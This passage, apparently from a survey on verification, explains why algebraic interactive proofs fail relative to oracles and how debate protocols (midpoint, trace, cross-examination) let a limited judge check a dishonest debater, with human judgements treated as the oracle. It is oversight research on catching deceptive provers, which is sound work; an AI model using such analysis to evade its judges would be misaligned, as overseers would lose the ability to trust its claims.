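The protocol ends with one claim about the value of the input's extension at a single random point. The verifier has the input, so it calculates this value itself.

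For an input of length n, the verifier takes time n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, and uses memory proportional to log S. The total length of the messages is d times a power of log S, and the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier therefore saves the most time on wide, shallow circuits like the one for matrix multiplication. It saves nothing if d is close to S, as it can be when each step depends on the one before.

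The verifier must also evaluate the extensions of add and mult without reading the whole circuit. It can do this if the circuit has a short description, such as a program with logarithmic memory that can print it. For other circuits, the verifier can evaluate the extensions before it sees the input, but can use the results for only one proof.

### An oracle gate in the last check

Now suppose the verifier doesn't know the formula (x₁ or x₂) and x₃. It has only an oracle O that gives the same answers, "yes" on 011, 101 and 111 and "no" on the other five strings. The sum is still 3. With the same challenges, an honest prover sends the same polynomials as before, and the last claim is again that the extension equals 5 at (17, 5, 40).

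With the formula, the verifier needed only a few additions and multiplications to check this. But O takes three bits, and 17, 5 and 40 are not bits. The verifier could write the three numbers in binary and query O on the resulting 21-bit string. O has an answer for every string, but its answer on this one need not be related to its answers on three-bit strings.

The extension does have a value at (17, 5, 40), and the verifier can calculate it from O's eight answers. Each three-bit string has a weight, and the value is the sum of the weights of the strings for which O answers "yes". A string's weight is the product of three factors, one for each bit. The factor is r if the bit is 1 and 1 − r if the bit is 0, where r is the challenge for that bit. For example, the weight of 011 is (1 − 17) × 5 × 40 = −3,200, which is 32 in this field.

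| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 29 | 35 | 90 | 32 | 26 | 7 | 18 | 67 |

The weights of 011, 101 and 111 add up to 106, which is 5 in this field, as it should be, but the verifier needed all eight answers to work this out. A weight is zero only if one of the challenges is 0 or 1, which is unlikely in a large field. When no weight is zero, skipping even one query leaves two possible values.

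For strings of n bits, this calculation takes 2ⁿ queries, enough for the verifier to count the "yes" answers itself without a prover.

### Why the prover's word is not enough

The prover knows all of O's answers and can calculate the extension at any point, so the verifier could ask it for the value. This goes wrong if the prover lies. In the parity debate, O's answers on 000 to 111 are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the parity is odd. Suppose the prover wants the verifier to believe that it is even. It pretends that O's answer on 111 is 0 and follows the protocol as if the altered list were the real one.

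| | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed number of 1s | 5 | 4 |
| Polynomial in round 1 | 3 − X | 3 − 2X |
| Claim after challenge 17 | 87 | 70 |
| Polynomial in round 2 | 18X − 16 | X − 16 |
| Claim after challenge 5 | 74 | 90 |
| Polynomial in round 3 | 69 − 64X | 69 − 48X |
| Claim after challenge 40 | 34 | 68 |

Both provers pass the check in every round. When the verifier asks for the extension at (17, 5, 40), the honest prover answers 34 and the lying prover answers 68. Each answer matches that prover's earlier messages, and 68 would be the right value if O's answer on 111 were 0. The verifier can expose the lie only by querying O on 111, and nothing in the conversation indicates that string. The algebra therefore gives a verifier that makes one random query no better chance of finding the lie than the coin-tossing judge had in the parity debate.

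Debates and algebraic proofs can both start from a formula with oracle gates. In a debate, Alice and Bob set the variables to 0 or 1, so every gate receives a string of bits and the judge can query O on it. In the algebraic proof, the verifier's challenges set the variables to random field elements, where the gate's value is defined only by a polynomial that the verifier cannot evaluate. The challenges have to come from a large field because the error bound depends on the field's size. Restricting them to 0 and 1 would make the verifier the coin-tossing judge again.

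Shamir's protocol fails at the same point, because the verifier can't carry out the final evaluation for a formula with oracle gates. A powerful prover can still calculate all its messages, and the checks on sums, products and reduced degrees still work.

Where GKR fails depends on where the oracle enters the circuit. If O's answers are the circuit's input, as they are for parity, the protocol runs correctly through every layer and fails at the last check, when the verifier has to evaluate the extension of the input. For 2³⁰ answers, adding them in pairs takes only 30 layers, but this check takes more than a billion queries. If the circuit has oracle gates further up, the protocol fails when it reaches their layer. The formula for Vᵢ would then have to include the extension of O, so sum-check would again end with a value of that extension that the verifier can't calculate.

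According to Chen and colleagues, the underlying assumption is that the computation is given in a well-defined mathematical form, such as a Turing machine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that the efficient methods from interactive proof theory apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions. When the program is known, the verifier can build a polynomial from the program's individual operations and evaluate it at any point. An oracle gives the same answers on bits but provides no operations to translate into a polynomial.

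When Lund and colleagues published their method, they wrote, "Our result does not relativize," and cited an oracle that Fortnow and Sipser had already built, relative to which some co-NP language has no interactive proof. Most theorists had believed that interactive proofs could do little more than NP. As far as Lund and colleagues knew, theirs was the first result to hold despite a published oracle relative to which it fails. That oracle also shows that no repair to the method can work for every O, which doesn't follow from the failure of the last check alone.

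In the parity example, the algebraic verifier lacks only one trustworthy number, the value of O's extension at (17, 5, 40). If it could look this up, it would find 34 and reject the claim of 68. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a verifier with access to the extension of its input runs in time polynomial in d and log S, however long the input is. To check the parity of 2³⁰ answers, it would look up one value instead of making about a billion queries.

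## Could some other single-prover proof work with every oracle?

No single-prover proof can work with every oracle. The algebraic verifier fails because it can't calculate one number, but even a proof that never needs that number must fail with some oracle. The argument makes no assumptions about the method of proof, and it involves changing just one of the oracle's answers.

### Flipping one answer

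Suppose a verifier checks the parity of N oracle answers with the help of one prover. The verifier may exchange any kind of message with the prover, do any amount of computation and toss any number of secret coins, but it makes at most q oracle queries. As in any interactive proof, it accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 2/3, and a false claim from any prover with probability at most 1/3.

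Take an oracle O for which the parity is odd. The honest prover claims that it is odd, and the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3. Now pick one of the N strings at random and flip O's answer on it. The parity becomes even, so the claim is false, but a dishonest prover can still defend it by sending the messages the honest prover would have sent before the flip.

The verifier can detect the flip only by querying that one string. Until it does, it receives the same messages and answers as before, so with the same coin tosses it behaves the same way. We picked the string without regard to the verifier's queries, so the chance that it is among them is at most q/N. Averaged over the choice of string, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/N. To bring this down to 1/3, q must be at least N/3.

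If the list has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) answers, a verifier that makes a million queries has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the flipped answer. It would need more than 366 billion queries to satisfy the definition of an interactive proof. A midpoint debate about the same list takes 40 rounds and one query.

The argument doesn't apply to debate because Bob responds to the flip by leading the judge to the flipped string. With a single prover, every message comes from the party that wants to hide the flip.

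Some claims are much easier to check than parity, such as the claim that O answers "yes" to at least one string. The prover can name such a string and the verifier can query it. If there is only one "yes", flipping it makes the claim false, but the verifier always queries that string. Flipping any other answer leaves the claim true. The opposite claim, that O answers "no" to every string, is as hard to check as parity, because one flip anywhere makes it false.

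### One oracle for all verifiers

So far, the flipping argument produces a different oracle on which each verifier fails. To show that IPᴼ and PSPACEᴼ differ, we need a single oracle O on which every verifier fails.

We can build O the way Baker and colleagues built their oracle B. We go through all polynomial-time verifiers one at a time. For each, we choose a new length n large enough that the verifier can query fewer than a third of the 2ⁿ strings of that length, and that no earlier verifier could query any of them on its own test input. By the flipping argument, the verifier fails on some list of answers for these strings. Either the honest prover can't convince it of a true claim, or a dishonest prover can convince it of a false one. We use that list as O's answers at length n.

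If we replace parity with the claim that every answer is "no", the same construction gives an oracle relative to which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof. Fortnow and Sipser published this result in 1988. Russell and Sundaram note that it implies the weaker statement that IPᴼ and PSPACEᴼ differ.

The result shows only that at least one such oracle exists. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) points out, however, that IPᴼ and PSPACEᴼ are equal if O solves a PSPACE-complete problem. The verifier can then translate the whole question into one query and ignore the prover. Fortnow and Sipser built their oracle specifically to defeat verifiers, so one might suspect that a typical oracle would not defeat them.

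### Almost every oracle

A natural way to choose a typical oracle is to toss a fair coin for each of its answers. Chang and colleagues used parity to prove that IPᴼ and PSPACEᴼ differ with probability one for such a random oracle.

Their proof pairs up oracles that differ only in their answer on one string, so one oracle in each pair has odd parity and the other has even parity. If the verifier seldom queries that string, it behaves almost identically with both oracles, so it must fail with at least one of them. The verifier can't query every string often, so for some string this reasoning covers nearly all the pairs. For strings of length 40 and a verifier that makes a million queries, their bound implies that the verifier fails for at least 49.999% of oracles, compared with 50% for a verifier that always answers "odd".

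They show that any polynomial-time verifier succeeds for at most two thirds of oracles once n is large enough. They then choose lengths so far apart that a verifier working on one can't query strings of the next. The chance that it succeeds at the first 50 of these lengths is at most (2/3)⁵⁰, less than two in a billion, and the chance that it succeeds at all of them is zero. There are infinitely many verifiers, but we can put them in a numbered list, so their chances of succeeding at every length still add up to zero.

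Chang and colleagues also proved that a random oracle almost surely leaves some co-NP problem without an interactive proof. They couldn't prove this with the claim that every answer is "no", because that claim is nearly always false for a random oracle and a verifier could always reject it. They needed a claim that is true about as often as it is false, and that a small change to the oracle can make false.

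For strings of length 40, their problem uses about a million blocks of 20 strings each. The claim is that no block contains only "yes" answers. Each block has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing only "yes" answers, so there is about a 37% chance that no block does and about a 37% chance that exactly one does. To make a true claim false, we change all the answers in one random block to "yes". A verifier with a thousand queries can look into at most a thousand blocks, so it will almost certainly miss the change. But anyone who knows which block it is can prove the claim false with 20 queries, which puts the problem in co-NPᴼ.

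Adding more provers doesn't help if they cooperate, since they can all ignore a flipped answer. Chang and colleagues state that their results extend to this case, though they leave out the details.

### What a single prover can still do

Chang and colleagues found one kind of single-prover proof that works with every oracle. They defined a class called IPP, in which the verifier must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false claims with probability below 1/2. These two probabilities can be arbitrarily close, whereas an ordinary interactive proof requires a gap between them, such as the gap between 2/3 and 1/3. Under the IPP definition, IPPᴼ = PSPACEᴼ for every oracle O.

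The protocol is the midpoint debate, except that the verifier tosses coins to make Bob's choices, as the judge does in the parity example. An honest prover always passes, but one who lies about a T-step computation fails with probability at least 1/T, because at least one step must be wrong.

This alone doesn't satisfy the definition, since the verifier accepts false claims nearly all the time. The verifier therefore first tosses more coins and rejects outright slightly less than half the time. For the parity of eight answers, it then accepts a true claim with probability 17/32, or about 53%, and a false claim with probability at most 119/256, or about 46%.

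For 2⁴⁰ answers, the guaranteed difference between the two probabilities is less than one in a trillion. To have a good chance of catching a lie, the verifier would have to repeat the coin-tossing check about a trillion times, and with about that many queries it could read every answer itself. So although the equality holds for every oracle, checking it this way saves the verifier no work.

No other protocol would do much better than the coin-tossing check. The flipping argument shows that for parity, a verifier with q queries can't guarantee a difference of more than q/N between its probabilities of accepting true and false claims. The coin-tossing check makes one query and, before the outright rejections, achieves a difference of 1/N.

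### Why random oracles were a poor guide

In their random oracle hypothesis of 1981, Bennett and Gill proposed that any relationship between complexity classes that holds with probability one for a random oracle also holds without an oracle. Baker and colleagues had found oracles that gave opposite answers to P versus NP, and random oracles seemed to offer a way to choose between the answers. Bennett and Gill argued that random oracles "appear more benign" because they have no structure, whereas people usually design other oracles to help or hinder particular computations.

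IP and PSPACE differ with probability one for a random oracle, but they are equal without one. Early evidence had suggested that classes that differ for a random oracle would also differ without one. Bennett and Gill proved that P and NP differ with probability one for a random oracle, as do NP and co-NP, and most theorists believe that these classes also differ without an oracle.

Others had found counterexamples to the hypothesis, some of which used classes with unusual properties or applied relativization twice. Chang and colleagues considered their own counterexample the most natural and compelling. Their result about IPP makes the hypothesis look even less reliable. Without an oracle, IP, IPP and PSPACE are the same class. A random oracle separates IP from PSPACE but does not separate IPP from PSPACE, although IP and IPP differ only in how large a gap the verifier must achieve.

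The algebraic verifier depends on the structure of the computation, so a random oracle removes what makes IP equal to PSPACE. The oracle's lack of structure is therefore not neutral, although Bennett and Gill took it to be.

Oracle results in general also became weaker evidence about what people could prove. In 1984, John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had yet solved a problem for which different oracles gave conflicting answers, and that people generally took this to mean such problems were beyond the mathematics of the time. IP versus PSPACE was such a problem, and it was solved only a few years later. Chang and colleagues concluded that a result about random oracles shouldn't discourage anyone from trying to prove the opposite without an oracle.

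### When the black box is part of the task

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, agree that oracle results are generally weak evidence about complexity classes without oracles. They study oracles because some computations people want to check contain a component that a proof would ideally treat as a black box.

Their example is a hash function, which scrambles one string into another in a way that is hard to reverse. A prover might claim to know a string x that produces a given string y after a thousand applications of the function. With known methods, the computation needed for such a proof depends on the size of a circuit for the function, multiplied by a thousand. If the proof could treat the function as an oracle, the size of the circuit wouldn't matter.

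Chiesa and Liu show that for a random oracle this is impossible in general. They work with probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written proofs that a verifier samples in a few places, and their results carry over to interactive proofs. Without an oracle, a verifier can check a computation of t steps in time that grows only with the length of the input and the logarithm of t. It reads a fixed number of bits of the proof, however large t is. With a random oracle, Chiesa and Liu rule out two kinds of saving:

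- For ordinary computations of t steps, no such proof system lets the verifier always finish in a time that becomes a negligible fraction of t as t grows.
- For computations that check a solution supplied by the prover, such as the string x, the verifier can't always manage with reading a negligible fraction of t bits of the proof, even if it may run for longer than t steps.

The theorem of Chang and colleagues compares a polynomial-time verifier with a machine that may run for exponentially many steps. It therefore leaves open whether a verifier could check a shorter computation of t steps in, for example, about √t steps. Chiesa and Liu rule this out as a general method.

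Chiesa and Liu also consider oracles with more structure, including random low-degree polynomials. The flipping argument doesn't work for these, because changing one value of a low-degree polynomial gives a function that is no longer a low-degree polynomial. Any two different low-degree polynomials disagree on most points. Chiesa and Liu use another method to show that the verifier must still read a substantial part of the proof when the prover supplies a solution. Parity involves no such solution, so this doesn't contradict the earlier observation that a verifier could check parity by looking up one value of the extension.

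All these theorems require soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers often settle for less, and call a protocol an argument if it is sound only against efficient cheaters. It is succinct if checking takes far less work than the computation itself. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove that even succinct arguments can't handle all computations that query a random oracle. ("ROM" stands for "random oracle model", in which every party can query the same random oracle.)

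The parity example shows why limiting the dishonest prover's computing power doesn't help. The dishonest prover only has to run the honest prover's program while pretending that one randomly chosen oracle answer is flipped, so if the honest prover is efficient, the dishonest one is too. Cryptography usually protects a verifier by making successful cheating require a huge amount of computation, but here cheating takes almost no more computation than being honest.

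Proofs about hash functions can get around these results. A hash function's program is public, so a proof can include every one of its operations instead of treating the function as an oracle. Researchers have designed hash functions with small arithmetic circuits to make this more efficient, and the cryptocurrency Zcash uses an elliptic curve called Jubjub for the same purpose. Chiesa and Liu take their theorems as strong evidence that such efforts are necessary.

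The failure of the random oracle hypothesis doesn't help when the task itself depends on an oracle whose workings nobody can inspect. A theorist can drop the oracle when asking whether IP equals PSPACE, because the question doesn't involve one. But when a computation depends on a million human judgements, those judgements are the oracle, and the computation can't be done without them. Chen and colleagues accept the impossibility result for computations whose output depends on every oracle answer being correct. They look for single-prover proofs for robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change.

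## Do all forms of debate relativize?

Not all forms of debate relativize. A debate can have two opposed debaters and still lose power when everyone can query an oracle. One requirement is that the judge reads enough of the debate to know which string to query. In the parity debate with eight answers, Bob's three choices of a half identify that string, so a judge who read only two of them would be left with two candidate strings. A judge who reads very little of a debate may therefore be unable to use the oracle properly.

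### A judge who reads a few bits

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a format in which Alice and Bob write out a whole debate of polynomial length, and the judge reads only a constant number of bits. The judge chooses which bits to read by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n. If the correct answer is "yes", Alice can make the judge accept every time. If it is "no", Bob can keep the probability of acceptance to at most 1/2. Without an oracle, these checkable debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, just as ordinary debates do.

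The proof first shows that the judge only has to read a constant number of whole messages. Alice and Bob play the game for a quantified formula, but each message restates the sender's strategy so far, as a tree of replies to every line of play the opponent has tried. Honest debaters never take back a reply, so their trees only grow. At the end, the judge compares the last two trees, which have exactly one line of play in common. If this line sets all the variables, the judge evaluates the formula. Otherwise one of the debaters has been stalling, so the judge picks one of Alice's earlier messages at random and reads it together with Bob's message just before it.

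If Alice is stalling, she can pass this check only at messages that extend the common line further than any of her earlier ones. With 100 variables, there are at most 99 such messages. If the debate has 1,003 messages, the judge picks one of 500 places to check, so Alice gets away with stalling at most 20% of the time.

This part of the proof uses no algebra. The judge evaluates the formula only on values of 0 and 1, so the formula could contain oracle gates, and the argument appears to hold for every oracle.

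The construction uses algebra to let the judge read single bits instead of whole messages. The debaters encode their messages with an error-correcting code built from low-degree polynomials, so the encodings of any two different messages differ at a large fraction of positions. Alice then adds a final message. For each possible result of the judge's coin tosses, it contains a proof that either the judge would have accepted after reading the messages in full or Bob encoded one of his messages badly. The judge spot-checks one of these proofs and checks that Alice copied Bob's messages correctly.

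Such proofs exist because of the PCP theorem, which says that any claim with a short, checkable proof also has a proof that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits. The version Condon and colleagues use relies on low-degree polynomials, much as the proof of IP = PSPACE does. If the judge queries an oracle, the claim that the judge would have accepted depends on the oracle's answer, and nobody can write that answer as a polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem, like IP = PSPACE, is false when computations may query an oracle.

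### Too few bits to name a string

No other construction would let a judge with so few coins and bits work with every oracle. Suppose the judge tosses 20 coins and reads 3 bits of the debate. The coins and bits have 2²³ possible combinations, about 8.4 million. If the judge makes at most 1,000 queries for each combination, it can query at most 8.4 billion strings, whatever Alice and Bob write. That is fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the strings of length 100, so the judge has practically no chance of finding a single flipped answer.

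A polynomial-time machine could query all the strings that such a judge might reach, leaving an ordinary PSPACE problem with no oracle. Russell and Sundaram conclude that if some oracle made these debates as powerful as exponential time, then P and PSPACE must differ. If they were equal, a polynomial-time machine could solve the remaining problem too, and polynomial time would equal exponential time relative to that oracle, which is impossible.

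Their main result applies even when the judge may toss polynomially many coins and read up to a fixed polynomial number of bits, such as 5n or 5n². Relative to a random oracle, such debates almost surely fail to decide some problem in NPᴼ, though an ordinary verifier could decide the same problem with one message from one prover.

The problem is to decide whether O marks any string of a certain length m. A string is marked if O answers "yes" to m questions, each made by adding a 1 and some zeros to the string. A random oracle marks a given string with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so it marks one string of length m on average. It is about equally likely to mark none and to mark exactly one, as with the blocks in Chang and colleagues' co-NP problem.

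If the judge can read on the order of nᵏ bits, Russell and Sundaram set m to n²ᵏ. Take k = 1 and n = 100, so that m is 10,000, and suppose the judge reads 500 bits and makes at most a million queries. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Fix the judge's coin tosses. The 500 bits can come out in 2⁵⁰⁰ ways, and each leads to fewer than 2²⁰ queries. All possible debates together can therefore lead the judge to questions about fewer than 2⁵²⁰ strings.
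2. Choose one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 10,000 at random. The chance that any debate could lead the judge to it is below 2⁻⁹⁴⁸⁰.
3. Start with an oracle that marks no string of this length, and for which Bob can win. Change its answers so that it marks the randomly chosen string. Alice should now win, but Bob can play as before, and the judge will almost certainly behave as before too.

So the judge fails on one of the two oracles. Repeating this at infinitely many lengths, as Chang and colleagues did, gives the result for a random oracle.

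Alice knows the marked string and can write it down in full. An ordinary judge would read it, make 10,000 queries and accept, but a judge limited to reading 500 bits can't read enough of it to ask about it. Raising the limit would solve this problem, but any fixed polynomial limit fails on another problem with longer strings.

### When a logarithmic number of bits is enough

A more recent result seems to contradict this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate combined, that a deterministic judge must read to decide correctly. This number matters because human judges have limited time. The paper shows that log₂ s + 3 bits are enough if a circuit with s two-input gates computes the answer.

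Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or the output gate if Alice gave it the value 0. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the values Alice gave the gate and its two inputs. If Alice is right about the answer and writes the true values, Bob has no gate to name. If she is wrong, she must either give some gate a value that doesn't follow from its inputs or write 0 for the output gate, and Bob can name that gate.

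For example, a circuit can compute the parity of 2³⁰ input bits with about a billion gates, each of which finds the parity of two bits. Alice writes down roughly a billion values, and the judge reads 33 bits.

The same method extends to all of PSPACE. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation the judge would have used to decide it. Bob names one gate, and the judge checks only that gate. The number of bits the judge reads is logarithmic in the size of the judge's circuit, and so in the length of the input.

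Conversely, a judge that reads a·log₂ n bits can reach only about nᵃ positions across all its possible runs. The debaters can therefore leave out the rest of the debate, and a table of polynomial size can describe the judge. Debates with logarithmic reading thus solve exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which are those that a machine with polynomial memory can solve if it also gets a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length.

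A judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which requires reading at least about log₂ n bits. Letting the judge flip coins would save at most about three bits. Proving a stronger lower bound may be very hard, since showing that some explicit problem needs log₂ n + 6 bits would show that it needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for explicit problems is about 5n gates.

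*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that an input of a million bits needs at least about 20 queries, however complex the problem. The number guaranteed to be enough depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, it is only 43.

Condon and colleagues' judge needed only a constant number of bits because reading the input didn't count toward that number and the judge could use random coins to choose which bits to read. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* reduces the overhead of their construction. If circuits of size s define the original debate, the new debate has length close to s, and the judge uses only slightly more than log₂ s coins. These coins replace the log₂ s bits Bob uses to name a gate. But a judge who checks random positions can reliably find an error only if a code spreads it over many of them. Bob can point to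 a single wrong gate, so Alice can write her values without a code.

### What an oracle question costs

A judge who reads only logarithmically many bits of a debate can decide any problem in PSPACE when there is no oracle, but Russell and Sundaram show that 5n² bits can be too few for NP when there is one. The proof of the logarithmic bound covers only circuits without oracle gates, and the paper lists the effect of questions about human values as an open problem. The paper doesn't discuss Russell and Sundaram's theorem, so the following explanation is an inference from the two proofs.

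Suppose the judge's circuit has m gates, some of which are oracle gates that take a question of l bits. If Bob names an ordinary gate, the judge reads two input values. If he names an oracle gate, the judge must read all l bits of the question, query O, and compare O's answer with Alice's value, which brings the total to log₂ m + l + 1 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly observed in 2023 that an ordinary step of a computation depends on a constant number of earlier positions, but an oracle step may depend on l of them.

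In the example with marked strings, each question has more than 10,000 bits and the judge can read 500. So the two theorems agree.

Russell and Sundaram's counting argument also implies that no other protocol would let the judge read far fewer bits. For any given coin tosses, a judge that reads b bits and makes q queries can query at most q·2ᵇ different strings across all possible values of those bits. To find one string hidden among 2ˡ, it must therefore read at least roughly l − log₂ q bits. With l = 10,000 and a million queries, that is about 9,980 bits. Alice could write out all 2ˡ of O's answers to avoid the queries, but then Bob would need l bits to say which answer is wrong.

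If the oracle is a person who judges a 3,000-character page, each question is about 24,000 bits at eight bits per character. Bob's pointer adds perhaps 40 more bits. The amount the judge reads is then no longer logarithmic, but it is still about one page, even if the computation has a trillion steps.

### A second debater who plays at random

Even when the judge reads everything, debate needs an opponent who is trying to win in order to relativize. Russell and Sundaram consider debates in which Alice plays as well as she can but her opponent picks every message at random. For every oracle O, these debates decide exactly the problems in IPᴼ.

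They again prove this only "By simulation." In an interactive proof, the verifier can play the random debater by tossing coins and sending the results to the prover. Conversely, a random debater's messages can supply the coin tosses for an interactive proof. However, a verifier may keep its coins secret, while Alice sees everything the random debater writes. Complexity theorists had already shown that a verifier loses no power by revealing its coins, and their proof works with any oracle.

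If Bob chooses his messages at random, while the rules of the debate and the judge's access to O stay the same, the power of debate falls from PSPACEᴼ to IPᴼ, which is strictly smaller for almost every oracle. In the parity debate, a random Bob helps no more than the coin-tossing judge, who almost always misses a single false answer in a long list. In practice, a Bob who wants to win but doesn't know which half is wrong would do no better.

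Without an oracle, debate loses no power if Bob plays at random. Interactive proofs with public coins already have this form, and they decide all of PSPACE. *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, extends this to judges who read only a constant number of bits. Random challenges work in these systems because of the algebra. With an arbitrary oracle, the debate needs a player who knows where the error is and wants the judge to see it.

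Being able to read enough and having an opponent with a reason to object are separate requirements. Relative to a random oracle, interactive proofs and debates with a fixed polynomial limit on reading can each decide problems that the other can't. A single prover can send a very long marked string to a verifier who reads all of it. In a debate with limited reading, Bob can refute a false claim that no short string is marked, whereas a single prover has no reason to refute its own claim.

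### Fewer rounds and secret questions

The midpoint debate needs polynomially many rounds. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian found much shorter games for PSPACE, in which each prover takes a single turn and both move in parallel. These are refereed games, in which two provers compete but the verifier can hide information from them, for example by asking one prover a question that the other can't see. With polynomially many turns, refereed games can decide everything in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

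Feige and Kilian's proofs rely on algebra. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* traces their result for EXP to the arithmetization of Lund and colleagues, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the methods behind the short games as non-relativizing. According to *Class Description*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes, refereed games stay within EXP relative to any oracle but equal EXP only "unrelativized". The entry for the short games, also called *Class Description*, makes the same distinction for PSPACE.

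The use of algebra shows only that these proofs don't relativize, and not that the equalities fail for some oracle.

The extra power of the long games depends on the verifier's secrets. If the verifier makes its coins public, the games can decide only problems in PSPACE. Hiding one debater's messages from the other does not restore the extra power. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz study judges who read the debate without asking questions. They find that when such judges run in polynomial time, debates with and without hidden messages both decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

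### Cross-examination

Debate can also go beyond PSPACE without algebra. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent that can't communicate or see each other's questions. They wanted to stop a dishonest debater from changing the meaning of an ambiguous claim whenever it was challenged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that a machine can check in exponential time.

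A Sudoku with 2¹⁰⁰ rows is a problem of this kind if a short program specifies its starting numbers. Alice claims it has a solution, which is far too long for her to write down. Bob can ask a fresh copy of Alice about any cell. Because each copy sees only one question, the answers together form one fixed grid. If the puzzle has no solution, this grid must break a rule, for example by repeating a number within a row. Bob finds the two conflicting cells, and the judge asks two new copies of Alice about them. If the puzzle has a solution, Alice's copies can all answer from it, and Bob finds nothing wrong.

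In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down every value and Bob points to one gate, whereas here the record would be too long to write, so the copies of Alice replace it. The method works with any oracle as long as the oracle queries are short enough for the judge to read. For example, if a rule of the puzzle depends on O, the judge can query O on the string in question.

Two cooperating provers who can't communicate can also prove any NEXP statement, since the verifier can compare their answers. But neither prover will point out a broken rule, so the verifier has to find one by random checks, which again requires algebra and fails with a random oracle. Cross-examination avoids the algebra by leaving the search to Bob, who may have to question Alice about exponentially many cells before he finds two that conflict.

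## What does checking one step of a trace demand of the honest debater?

So far the debaters have had unlimited computing power, which Irving and colleagues needed for their theorem that debate decides every problem in PSPACE. In a midpoint debate about the parity of 2¹⁰⁰ oracle answers, the judge follows 100 short rounds and makes one query, but Alice must compute the parity before she can defend it. At a billion answers a second, this would take her about 40 trillion years. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to 200 bits takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. They did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE, and they offered the theorem as an analogy.

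Limits on computing power could also favour liars. If Alice can write a false argument in a minute and Bob needs a century to find the error, Alice wins, even though Bob would win with optimal play.

### Counting the debaters' work

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed both problems in 2023 with doubly efficient debate, which they modelled on doubly efficient interactive proofs such as GKR. In their definition, the debater arguing for the correct answer must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the input and of a single oracle query. Ideally, the judge makes a constant number of queries.

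The first theorem is about the midpoint debate. Suppose a machine with access to an oracle solves a problem in T steps using memory S. Each honest debater then needs time proportional to T log T. The judge needs time proportional to S log T and makes a constant number of oracle queries (in fact, at most one).

The factor T is the time it takes to run M. Alice runs M once, keeps a record, and reads every midpoint off it. Bob runs M for T/2 steps to check the first midpoint, T/4 steps to check the second, and so on, which adds up to less than T. The factor log T comes from keeping track of M's position in its memory at every step, since that position is a number with up to about log T digits. The judge reads one midpoint of about S bits in each of log T rounds, or about S log T bits in total.

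To debate the parity of 2³⁰ answers, each debater does roughly 30 billion operations, while the judge reads about 1,800 bits and makes one query. The theorem still holds for 2¹⁰⁰ answers, but T is then exponential in the length of the strings, and no honest debater could do the work. The debate is doubly efficient only if T is polynomial in the input length.

This restriction excludes most of PSPACE. In principle, the judge could solve every remaining problem alone in polynomial time by running M and making up to T queries. But if each query requires a person's judgement, a million queries may be impractical, and a debate reduces them to one.

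### Writing out every step

The midpoint debate does little to reduce the judge's work if M uses a lot of memory. A machine that stores information about everything it has read may need nearly as many bits of memory as it takes steps, and the judge then has to read midpoints of that size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this with a second protocol, based on a trace, which is a record of what M writes at each step:

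1. Alice writes out the whole trace, which should end with the answer she is defending.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier places in the trace that M reads at that step.
3. The judge reads only those places and checks whether the named step follows from them. If M queries O at that step, the judge makes the same query.

This works for the same reason as the debate in which Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob finds such a step by running M himself and comparing the results.

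Bob has to name a step that is itself wrong, which he can do by naming the first step at which Alice's trace differs from the true one. Take the eight oracle answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, for which the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose Alice pretends that the third answer is 0 and writes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Her trace differs from the true one in the last six places, but only the third step is wrong, because each later step follows correctly from the one before it. If Bob named step 5, the judge would find that Alice's bit stays at 0 and that the fifth answer is 0, and would decide for Alice.

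The debaters' work is again proportional to T log T, and the judge again makes at most one query. The judge's time falls to about l log T, where l is the length of an oracle question, and no longer depends on M's memory. This is because the judge reads at most about l bits of the trace, and the address of each takes about log T digits. For a computation with 2³⁰ steps, ten million bits of memory and questions of 24,000 bits, the judge would read about 300 million bits in a midpoint debate and about 720,000 in a trace debate, mostly addresses.

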